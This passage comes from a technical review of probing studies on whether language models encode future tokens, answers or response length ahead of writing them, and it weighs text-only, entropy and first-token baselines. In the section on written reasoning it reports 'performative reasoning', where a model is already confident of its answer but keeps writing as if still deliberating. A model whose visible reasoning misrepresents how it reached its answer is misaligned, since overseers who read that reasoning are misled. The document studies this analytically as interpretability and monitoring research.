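A next-token shortcut would produce the same result, and the maps had no next-token baseline to rule one out. The result is therefore good evidence about what simple look-ahead probes detect, and a reason to be cautious about interpreting their accuracy as planning.

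The negative correlation is weaker evidence about what the model prepares, partly because $Q$ is a ratio. Suppose that removing one feature changes the next prediction by 1 and later predictions by 2 in total, while removing another changes them by 0.01 and 0.1. The first feature has the larger effect on later tokens, but its $Q$ is 2 and the second's is 10. If a map uses the first feature and not the second, this adds to the negative correlation even though the first matters more for later tokens.

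The maps can also miss pre-cached features that don't point to particular words. For example, a model might record that it is inside a class definition in a program so that it can close the definition correctly many lines later. That record could matter for later output but help little in guessing the token three positions ahead.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching matters more in larger models, while Rofin and colleagues found that features with delayed effects contribute less to look-ahead. Model size can't explain the difference, since Gemma 2 2B is close in size to the largest Pythia model. But the two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues' myopia gap is the accuracy a model loses when errors on later tokens can't shape computation at earlier ones. Rofin and colleagues' negative correlation describes which features a linear map uses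 to predict nearby tokens. A large model could do a lot of pre-caching, particularly for code and arithmetic, while a probe on ordinary text still got most of its accuracy from breadcrumbs.

The findings conflict only if the ability to decode later tokens measures pre-caching, and the Gemma result is a good reason not to assume that it does. Better look-ahead accuracy in a larger model would therefore not by itself show more preparation, since the larger model may just have richer features for predicting the next token. The same problem arises at longer distances, and *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports that look-ahead is mostly short even within written reasoning.

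A more direct test would combine the two methods. A researcher could train ordinary and myopic versions of the same model at several sizes, then train identical look-ahead probes on each. Errors on later tokens never influenced the earlier states of the myopic versions, so pre-caching can't explain what the probes recover from those states. If the probes did equally well on both versions, breadcrumbs and shared computation would be enough to explain look-ahead. If they did better on the ordinary version, and the difference grew with model size, pre-caching would be the likely reason. All the probes would need the next token as an extra input, because otherwise an easily predicted "York" could hide the difference.

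## The next candidate named against the final answer in written reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so predicting the answer near the start involves a much longer range than predicting the next few tokens of ordinary text. The reasoning often names several possible answers along the way. Just before a candidate's name appears, the hidden state has to encode that name, and this can look like information about the final answer.

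### Answers decodable from the start

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mainly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions.

The researchers tried to predict each model's eventual answer from its unfinished reasoning in three ways. An attention probe took one layer's hidden states for all tokens so far, learned how much weight to give each, and predicted the answer from the weighted combination. In forced answering, the researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an option immediately. Another language model, the monitor, read the partial reasoning and named the option the reasoning seemed to favour, if any.

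On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor caught up later. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually for all three methods. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning, meaning that the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

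The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 88.0% accuracy on MMLU-Redux, but this average covers all positions, including late ones where the text may already reveal the answer. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of probe. A linear probe on single hidden states averaged only 31.9%, not far above chance, which was about 28%.

The gap between probe and monitor is also hard to interpret, because the monitor was told not to solve the question itself and to give no answer unless the text showed a clear preference. On an easy question, a capable model could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer by answering correctly, without reading any of the reasoning. Forced answering shows that the model can already answer, but not that the remaining reasoning could no longer change the answer. This limit hardly matters for saving computation. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe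 was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed even earlier, at the colon that ends the prompt "Let's think step by step:". They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each task, they averaged the hidden states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", and used the difference as a linear probe.

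The probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging whether behavior is socially acceptable. It was 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a statement about sports is plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the task on which written reasoning improved accuracy most. This pattern makes sense if the models can answer the easier questions while reading them.

But the probe may be detecting a related concept rather than the answer itself. One question asks whether it is an anachronism that a soldier at Iwo Jima "spoke loudly into his iPhone". A hidden state that represents this scene as impossible would predict the answer even if the model had not yet computed one. Cox and colleagues favour the view that the probe detects general concepts, such as implausibility, that determine the answer in context.

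They also tested whether the probe's direction affects the answers by adding it to the hidden states while the model wrote its response. This changed answers more often than adding random directions of the same size. However, they added it at every position after the prompt, including those where the model writes the answer, so it may partly have biased the answer words directly. In one case, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest." In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the probe's AUROC on anachronisms exceeded 0.9, yet adding its direction barely changed the answers.

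Their term for these early answers, "pre-committed", also seems too strong. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers. But replacing it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed 52 to 78% of the answers about anachronisms. The models could evidently answer these questions without reasoning, but the text that followed could still change the answer.

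### Answers that appear only at the end

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports a much shorter horizon for tasks that require several dependent steps. The researchers probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks. They expected the second model to reason more decisively and so give an upper bound on planning. For each layer, they trained a small network to predict the final answer from one hidden state, and they tested these probes on 12 tasks.

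The clearest case is parity, where the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models count through the digits one by one. In the specially trained model, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94. The prompt contained the whole sequence, so the answer was fixed from the start, but the probe couldn't recover it until the model had finished counting.

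A running count would not have helped the probe much earlier than that. In one sample problem, 18 of the 41 digits are the target digit, so each remaining digit has nearly a 50% chance of switching the count between even and odd.

On knowledge questions, such as those in MMLU, the probe's accuracy rose early, as in the study by Boppana and colleagues. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it had to answer without reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* concludes that early hidden states contain only a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a planned chain of reasoning. The lower accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a small probe on one hidden state may miss information that the model's later layers can use.

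The experiment on reasoning length has a shortcut in the input. The probes predicted the length well for parity, where it grows with the number of digits in the prompt, but badly for a task about paths in a network, where it depends on a path the model still has to trace.

Both studies fit a simple account in which probes can decode an answer early if the model can produce it without written steps, and late if it can't. Like *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, *Why2Speak* (2026) found a late rise in probe performance. Its probes for a model's decision matched a text-only baseline through the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached an AUROC of 0.976 only at the end. However, none of these experiments compares the final answer with the candidate the model is about to name.

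### Two targets at the same position

Han and colleagues made this comparison in November 2026 with a method they call emission-controlled dual-target probing. They found places where a model was about to name a wrong candidate, or distractor. At the token just before the name, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another of the same type to predict the final answer. Since the two targets always differ at these places, the two probes can't both succeed by using the same information.

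The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles such as chains of rules. Every candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random place, so neither its wording nor its position reveals whether it is correct. The models were Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. Both models were prompted to write out their reasoning and finish with an answer line.

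The probe compresses the hidden state to four numbers, does the same to a vector for each candidate, and chooses the candidate that matches best. For Qwen3.5-4B, whose hidden states have 2,560 numbers, this takes 2 × 4 × 2,560 = 20,480 weights. Han and colleagues kept the probe small to limit how much it could learn on its own.

With $K$ candidates, the chance level is $1/K$ for the final answer and, as explained earlier, $1/(K-1)$ for the next mention, which is never the correct candidate. Han and colleagues define the emission gap as the difference between the two probes' gains over chance:

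$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\Big] - \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the next mention and $F$ is the final answer. Because $K$ varies between puzzles, the researchers average both chance levels over the test items.

The main analysis used the first distractor that Qwen3.5-4B named before it had mentioned the correct answer, which gave 353 items. The probe for the next mention was right in 96.6% of them, 73.2 points above the chance level of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right in 22.1%, 3.5 points above its chance level of 18.6%, and this gain was too small to pass the researchers' threshold. The two gains differ by about 70 points.

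Even those 12 extra items may not reflect information about the final answer. A probe that could detect which candidate is named next could rule that candidate out, because it is never the answer here, and guess among the others. It would be right 23.4% of the time, slightly more often than the actual probe. On a larger set of 883 items, which includes distractors mentioned later than the answer, the final-answer probe scored 23.2% and passed the threshold, but ruling out the next candidate named would give 23.6%.

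The table shows the three main comparisons, in percent, with chance levels in brackets. The published gaps are medians over three training runs, so they can differ slightly from the gaps you get by subtracting the accuracies.

| Model and task | Items | Next mention | Final answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) | 57.5 |
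| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 70.5 (21.1) | 16.6 (17.3) | 51.1 |

Logical Deduction is a public set of puzzles about the order of five or seven objects. Its evidence is weaker because only 61 responses named a distractor before the correct answer, and the researchers had set a minimum of 150 in advance. They therefore used the first mention of a distractor in every response, even when it came after the correct answer.

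The final layer's state has to predict the next token, but the result also holds at earlier layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, at every layer tested from layer 20 of 32 onwards, probes decoded the next candidate named with at least 91% accuracy and the final answer with 19 to 23% accuracy. Neither was decodable at layer 16. Controls with shuffled labels and with random positions stayed near chance.

### The rise just before the answer

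As described earlier, the final-answer probe's accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer to 85.7% one token before it. Accuracy fell to 38.9% two tokens after the model had written the answer.

The rise in the probe's accuracy could by itself mean that the model worked out the answer late, as on the parity task. The fall is more informative, because if the probe were reading a lasting record of a decision, we would expect its accuracy to stay high after the model had written the answer. A signal that peaks just before the word and then fades looks more like preparation to write the word. But the model could still be storing the decision in another form, or at earlier positions that it can attend to.

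In the main comparison, though, the final-answer probe did badly, and confusing distractors with answers never inflated its score. The experiment shows that the hidden state contains a strong competing signal, but a more direct test of the confound would train a probe just before the answer is written and apply it just before a distractor. If the probe had learned to predict whichever candidate is mentioned next, it would output the distractor.

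The results also cover only correct responses that named a distractor before the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles, but only about a third of its correct responses met this condition. A response that goes straight to the right candidate may contain an early decision that this analysis can't detect. Llama-3.1-8B was right 51.1% of the time, so the restriction to correct responses excluded about half its data. Because the model's answer in a correct response is always the true one, the comparison can't separate information about what the model will say from information about what is correct.

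### Planting a signal to test the probe

A probe can fail because the information is absent or because the probe is too weak to find it. To check for weakness, Han and colleagues added the vector that represents the correct candidate to the hidden states, at full or fractional strength, and retrained the probe. If the probe still failed with this known signal present, its original failure would be little evidence that the information was absent.

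| Signal added | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| 3% of full strength | 24.9 | 21.7 |
| 10% of full strength | 31.7 | 28.9 |
| Full strength | 97.5 | 86.7 |

On DecisionDepth, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was clearly higher with a signal at a tenth of full strength than with none, so the probe could detect a fairly weak signal of this kind. On Logical Deduction, accuracy at the same signal strength was 17.7%, barely above chance, so the low score for the final answer there could be due to an insensitive probe.

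The test covers only one way of encoding the answer. The model might represent its answer along a different direction or spread it over several positions, and a probe that finds the planted vector could still miss the model's own answer. In a separate test, the researchers averaged hidden states from before the reasoning and trained probes of different sizes to read the answer from the average. As they increased the probe size to 6.3 million weights, accuracy on the training examples rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new examples never exceeded 19.3%. They didn't repeat this test at the positions before distractors.

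Planted signals also prevented a mistaken conclusion on MMLU. The researchers first represented each option by its text, but discarded that attempt because the probe could not reliably recover even a planted answer. They then gave each position in the option list its own code. With these codes, the probe recovered an answer planted at a tenth of full strength 88.2% of the time, but found the model's real answer at the end of the prompt only 26.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. Boppana and colleagues did find early answers, though they used different models and probes.

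### Interventions on the next mention

To test whether the decoded information affected the model's behavior, Han and colleagues changed the hidden states at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B. They first moved each state in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. As a check, they made this change just before the model wrote its answer, where a working method should have changed the answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from this intervention.

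They then used activation patching to replace the state before one candidate's name with the state from before another candidate's name in the same response. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, about as rarely as with no intervention (0.3%).

The effect on the next mention is unsurprising, because the state just before a name must contain what the model needs to write it. The lack of effect on the final answer would be more interesting, since it fits the idea that the next mention and the final answer are separate. But this experiment was exploratory, and the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none. The model could also still read the problem and its earlier reasoning at the other positions.

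### The opposite result on MMLU

When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning mode on, the final answer was a stronger signal than the next candidate named. They had fixed the rules for this experiment before generating the data, but only after similar attempts with two other models had failed their validity checks. One of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to go through the options from A to D and then state its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter it named mostly reflected the order of the list.

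For this experiment they used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, which receives all the hidden states so far. They now defined the next mention as the first option letter within the following 64 tokens. They tested every position in the reasoning where that letter differed from the model's final answer, and they kept incorrect responses. No test questions appeared in the training set.

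At layer 22, over 467 questions, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline, which always named the most common letter, by 23.0 points. The probe for the final answer beat its own baseline by 62.8 points. The next-letter probe's margin was 39.8 points smaller, with an interval from 33.6 to 45.9, and the difference was almost the same at layer 31.

Part of this difference comes from the targets. The next letter is harder to predict because it keeps changing during a response, whereas the final answer stays the same. Even the best single guess for each question would match the next letter only 57.7% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers divided each gain by the largest gain possible. The probes still did better on the final answer, achieving 86.8% of the possible gain, compared with 32.4% for the next letter.

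Other checks suggest that the final-answer probe picked up the model's own choice. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't just detecting which option was true. The DecisionDepth data can't rule out that possibility. Guessing the last letter mentioned would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points. The probe also beat the baseline by 40.2 points at positions before the model had referred to any option by letter.

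That last figure doesn't quite show that the answer was absent from the text. A model can write the content of an option, such as "the mitochondria", long before it writes "B". A text-only baseline given the question and the reasoning so far would show how much the hidden states add to what the text already reveals. Even if they add a lot, a strong early prediction would not tell us when the answer was settled, because later reasoning might still have changed it.

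### What could explain the reversal

Several things changed at once between the two experiments.

| | Next mention stronger | Final answer stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B or Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Task | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
| Reasoning mode | Off | On |
| Positions | One token before a distractor | Up to 64 tokens before another letter |
| Probe reads | One hidden state | All hidden states so far |
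| Responses | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |

The task may explain the difference. Many MMLU questions require only recall, so the answer may be available early, while a DecisionDepth puzzle has to be worked through. The probe positions could also matter, because the model must encode a name one token before writing it but doesn't need to 64 tokens before. This would help explain why the next mention became harder to decode on MMLU, but not why the final answer became easier to decode.

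The probe itself could explain the rise in the final answer. In DeepSeek-R1, the attention probe did far better than the linear probe on single states, so the information may be at a few earlier positions that a single-state probe does not read. The comparison with DecisionDepth is inexact, because that linear probe had to work at every position in the reasoning, whereas the DecisionDepth probe specialised in one kind of position.

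Han and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model and task by running Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both DecisionDepth and MMLU with the attention probe. The comparison failed because the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. For Qwen3.5-4B, training error fell for only 2 of 12 probes. For Qwen3-8B, one training run at each layer ended with a higher error than it started with. The researchers therefore did not calculate accuracies for DecisionDepth. The hidden states may still contain the next mention despite these failures, since the single-state probe had recovered it almost perfectly from Qwen3.5-4B just before the name.

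The MMLU half of the comparison is usable but exploratory, because the researchers revised the rules after one probe failed a training check. For Qwen3.5-4B at layer 19, the final answer was again the stronger signal, by 35.6 points. The same model has therefore shown both orders, so the choice of model alone is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

The task alone may not explain it either. Han and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on MMLU-Redux. Their attention probe, limited to the last 64 tokens and placed just before a wrong option, recovered the next option in 79.4% of cases and the final one in only 30.3%. They don't count this as support for their main result because the control with shuffled labels scored 42.6% instead of the expected 33.3%. The control probably scored higher because models tend to discuss options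 in order. Even with 42.6% as the chance level, the gap was still 33.2 points.

If these two weaker results hold up, the positions and the probe are the most likely causes. To test this, one could apply both the single-state probe and the full attention probe to Qwen3-8B's existing MMLU responses, one token before each wrong option. This would not require solving the training problem on DecisionDepth. If only the attention probe recovered the final answer, the probe would explain much of the reversal. If both recovered it, the task or the reasoning mode would be a more likely explanation.

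## Predicting success or length from the prompt: wording and difficulty as shortcuts

The experiments on written reasoning mostly predicted which answer a model would give, while other probes predict whether the answer will be correct or how long the response will be. Both outcomes depend heavily on the kind of prompt. Models get hard questions wrong more often, and a prompt that asks for 500 words usually gets a long reply. A probe can therefore do well by detecting the kind of prompt, even if the hidden state contains nothing specific to the response.

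Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 500 hard ones with 50% accuracy. A probe that detects only difficulty would then predict whether an answer is correct with an AUROC of 0.74. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, there is a 54% chance that the correct one belongs to an easy question and the incorrect one to a hard question, in which case the probe ranks them correctly. In another 40% of cases, both questions are equally difficult, and the tie counts as half.

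Fixing the first token, as in the "Step 1:" task, does not remove the difficulty shortcut, because the same questions are still hard and the probe still scores 0.74. To measure how much of a score comes from an input shortcut, researchers need a baseline that uses the prompt but not the hidden states.

### Word counts as a baseline

The usual text-only baseline ignores word order. It counts each word in the prompt and gives rare words more weight, in the simplest version as

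$$w(t,d) = n(t,d)\,\log\frac{N}{N_t}.$$

Here $n(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in prompt $d$, $N$ is the number of training prompts and $N_t$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every prompt gets a weight of zero. This scheme is called TF-IDF, for term frequency and inverse document frequency. Logistic regression then learns how strongly each word predicts one label or the other. For a fair comparison, the baseline and the probe must use the same training examples, test examples and labels.

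*Why2Speak* applied this baseline to Qwen3-8B, which followed a conversation between several people and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the text-only baseline. The 0.033 gap is no larger than the reported spread of either score. The probe's late rise to 0.976, however, put it far above the baseline.

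However, the baseline used only the conversation, while the late probe could also use the reasoning. *Why2Speak* acknowledges that a probe at the end may recover what the model has just written. The rise is good evidence that information about the decision appeared during the reasoning, but a classifier given the reasoning might also have found it.

The examples that called for an interruption came from scenarios written for that purpose, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could also score well on the mixture by telling these two sources apart, so the figures above come from comparisons within one type of scenario. They apply only to short, reconstructed conversations. On complete conversations, the probe kept a modest advantage over the baseline even before the reasoning began.

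The margin was largest for a version of the model that the researchers had trained to give its decision immediately. A probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only baseline. This gap is weak evidence of planning, because the decision is the next token. The baseline can use only what the prompt's words suggest about that token, so beating it doesn't rule out a first-token shortcut.

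Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that hidden states predicted correct answers little better than the prompt alone did. The study used 784 factual questions and compared each probe with the strongest of four prompt-only baselines. One baseline included the question's category: well known, obscure, or about events after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62%, 33% and 19% of these correctly, so the category alone is a useful predictor of success. Hidden states improved the prediction by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the variation between test sets.

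The probes did better at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, with a gain of 7.4 points. But nearly all the refusals opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's weights corresponded most closely to the token "as". The information that the hidden state added to the prompt was therefore largely the word the model was about to write. A probe at the end of the prompt needs both a text-only baseline and a first-token baseline.

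### One probe against several baselines

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show how much the choice of baseline matters. They wrote physics problems in four versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They called a problem "sensitive" if changing this detail could lower the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. This label describes the model's confidence across four prompts and is not strictly a property of later text, but the same shortcuts can affect a probe that predicts it.

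The researchers trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict sensitivity from the end of the prompt. The panel had 135 problems, 70 of them sensitive.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states at layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Classifier on next-token entropy | 0.727 |
| TF-IDF classifier on the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Language model as an untrained judge | 0.480 |

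Against the prompt's words, the probe leads by 0.11, and against the written reasoning by 0.16. Its lead over the entropy classifier is only 0.033. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is close to zero if one token has nearly all the probability and high if many tokens are plausible. Mishra and colleagues fitted a classifier to this measure with the same labels as the probe, which makes it a much tougher competitor than raw entropy with an arbitrary threshold.

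To see whether the lead could be luck, they resampled the problems 10,000 times and scored both predictors on the same sample each time. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't show that the probe is better. It doesn't show that the two predictors are equally good either, because the interval also includes leads larger than the probe's lead over TF-IDF. The probe also used the best-performing of 28 layers, and the interval doesn't account for that selection.

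The TF-IDF baseline tests whether the prompt's vocabulary is enough to match the probe's score, and the entropy baseline tests whether the probe adds to what the model's next-token probabilities already reveal. Since the model computes those probabilities from its own hidden state, a tie with entropy doesn't suggest that the probe relies on the prompt's wording. It does weaken a claim of forward-encoded information, because general uncertainty about the next token may explain the score. The same probe and data would look like a clear success if a researcher reported only the TF-IDF comparison, but inconclusive if they reported only the entropy comparison.

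The probe's mistakes also suggest that it used an input shortcut. Irrelevant numbers affected the model most when they nearly matched the correct answer. For example, a torque of 6.9 N·m in a separate system strongly affected a problem whose answer was 6.928 N·m. The probe's most confident errors were on problems that followed the same template as a sensitive one but had no such near match. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of problem. This was easier than it should have been, because 71% of the held-out problems belonged to a group of similar templates that also appeared in training.

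Difficulty explained less of the score. When the researchers removed the part that a probe for correct answers could explain, the AUROC fell only from 0.760 to 0.738.

### Two answers to the same question

A researcher can also hold the prompt constant by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. She then pairs each correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question and checks how often the probe scores the correct answer higher. The question's topic, wording and difficulty are the same for both answers, so a probe that relies only on them would perform at chance. In the invented example, the AUROC of the probe that detects difficulty would fall from 0.74 to 0.5.

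This comparison cannot test a probe at the end of the prompt, because the hidden state there is the same for every answer to the question. The states differ only after the model has written a few tokens. To test probes on earlier states, researchers can use matched prompts that differ in a single fact.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made comparisons both across questions and within individual questions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs every token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered artificial logic questions that list facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

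An earlier version of the experiment had read the hidden states just before the line "FINAL ANSWER". Kirin checked 1,557 responses from that version and found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning. The new version used only the first 48 tokens of each response and left out responses in which a detector found an answer already given. A linear probe received the average hidden state over the prompt and those 48 tokens, taken from three layers on each loop.

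The table shows how well different predictors distinguished correct from incorrect answers across questions. The second set contains only problems that need three or four steps of deduction.

| Questions | Baseline | AUROC of baseline | With hidden states | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 599 questions | Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, 1,164 questions | Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
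| Second set | Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The question features were the prompt's length, the number of deduction steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. Adding these to the baseline cut the gain on the second set by about two thirds. Whether any gain remains is uncertain. The interval just includes zero, but it depends on how the software divided the questions for cross-validation, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 alternative divisions.

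The last row also depends on a correction to the method. The earlier combined predictor compressed 24,576 numbers from the hidden states together with a handful of other features, which left the other features almost no influence. It therefore scored about the same as the hidden states alone, which reached 0.683 on the second set, and this would have looked like no gain over the baseline of 0.681. After Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards, the combined score rose to 0.734. The earlier method had hidden this gain, which is the opposite error from using a weak baseline, which can exaggerate a gain.

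The result was clearer for comparisons between answers to the same question. In the second set, 43 test questions had both correct and incorrect answers, which gave 73 pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. Difficulty can't explain this because it is the same for both answers in a pair, so the hidden states contained something that distinguished one attempt from another.

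The probe seems to detect how soon the model will commit to an answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion first. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the rest. Nearly all the conclusions came after the 48 tokens that the probe used, so this is information about later output. It may reflect a tendency to conclude early rather than any representation of whether the conclusion is right. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so confirming the finding would take a new experiment.

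The visible text carried much the same information. A TF-IDF classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens was right on 75% of the 73 pairs. Since the prompt is the same within a pair, the classifier must have used differences in the opening words of the reasoning. Comparing answers to the same question removes shortcuts in the prompt but not those in the text generated after it.

The finding also did not clearly extend beyond this task and model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe was right on 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). On another version of the Ouro model, it was right on 57% of 102 pairs (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance, but they are also consistent with a modest effect.

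### Stronger and weaker readers of the text

TF-IDF can easily underestimate how much can be predicted from the text. For example, a classifier that ignores word order cannot distinguish "if the engine starts, it is raining" from "if it is raining, the engine starts", which contain the same words but permit different deductions in a logic problem.

On the first set of logic questions, the TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC of 0.641 and the hidden-state probe had 0.758, a statistically significant difference. Kirin then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model often used for classification, on the same text, and it scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.770. Without this stronger baseline, one might have concluded that the hidden states contained information that no classifier could readily get from the words.

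A more complex text classifier does not always perform better. Qwen2.5-1.5B has more parameters than DeBERTa, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.552, below the simple word counts. DeBERTa's score also depended on how responses were labeled. Some responses contained more than one final answer, and when Kirin labeled each response by the first one instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. It is therefore worth training several text classifiers and comparing the probe with the best of them.

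Even a strong text classifier can't settle on its own whether a probe relies on a shortcut. Like the perfect probe described earlier, a classifier with unlimited computing power could work out the whole response from the prompt. If a powerful classifier matches the probe, that doesn't prove the probe uses a shortcut, because the classifier may have done a lot of computation of its own. The match does show that the prediction doesn't require the hidden state, which matters more to someone choosing a monitor than to someone studying planning.

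A probe can also beat a text classifier without detecting a plan. In Kazei's experiments with Llama 3.2 3B, probes for correct answers beat the strongest prompt-only baseline by 21 to 25 percentage points on two public sets of factual questions. Most of this margin remained after the study excluded refusals, so refusal openings can't account for it. The model may represent whether it can recall the fact, which word counts would miss. That would help predict success, but it need not include any words of the answer or a plan for the response.

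### When the prompt states the length

Length is simpler to test, because the main shortcut can be a number in the prompt. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a requested number of words. Their method rewards a model for coming close to that number and also trains it to count the words in its own responses. To test whether this improved planning, they probed three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one trained only with the length reward, and one trained with the full method.

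Zhang and colleagues gave each version of the model 100 prompts with target lengths from 128 to 512 words and recorded the actual length of each response. They then used ridge regression, a linear probe that penalises large weights, to predict this length from the hidden state at the first generated token. The version trained with the full method had the highest correlation between predicted and actual length. They interpret this as better planning before generation.

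They did not compare the probe with the length requested in the prompt. They used the actual length as the label so that the probe would measure the model's behavior rather than its understanding of the instruction. But the actual length differs from the requested length only by the model's error, so this choice matters less the more closely a model follows the request. On the benchmark that supplied the prompts, the average deviation from the requested length was 31% for the original model, 17% with the reward alone and 11% with the full method.

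A rough calculation shows what to expect from a probe that reads only the requested length. If $c$ is the request and $e$ is an error that averages zero whatever the request, the correlation between request and actual length is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}}.$$

Suppose the requested lengths are spread evenly between 128 and 512 words, the errors are normally distributed and scale with the requested length, and the benchmark's average deviations apply to these 100 prompts.

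| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average deviation | Correlation from the request alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 0.64 |
| Length reward only | 17% | 0.84 |
| Full method | 11% | 0.92 |

These assumptions affect the exact values but have little effect on their order. A model that follows length requests better will produce a higher correlation even if the probe detects only the number in the prompt. An input shortcut would therefore produce the reported advantage of the full method.

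The pattern across layers doesn't rule this out. The correlation was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the model forming a global length strategy. But, as in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, it may only show where attention brings in information from the prompt, in this case the requested number.

A better target would be the error, meaning the actual length minus the requested length. If a prompt asks for 300 words and the response has 330, the label is +30, and the requested length is no longer enough to predict most of it. The requested length may still help a little, because a model might tend to fall short on longer requests. The baseline should therefore use the requested length, the language and the type of task, and the test should measure how much adding the hidden state improves the prediction. A hundred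 prompts would probably be too few, since each hidden state has 3,584 numbers and the best-trained model makes only small errors.

The prompts in Dong and colleagues' length task did not set a target length to subtract. A researcher could still train a regression on the text of the requests alone and measure how much adding the hidden states improves its predictions.

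## Rhyming couplets: information that is present but not always used

A probe that predicts length can score well by detecting a number in the prompt, and a probe that predicts a rhyme can score well by detecting the last word of a line of verse. For rhymes, though, researchers have also intervened on the hidden states, so they can check whether the model uses what the probe detects.

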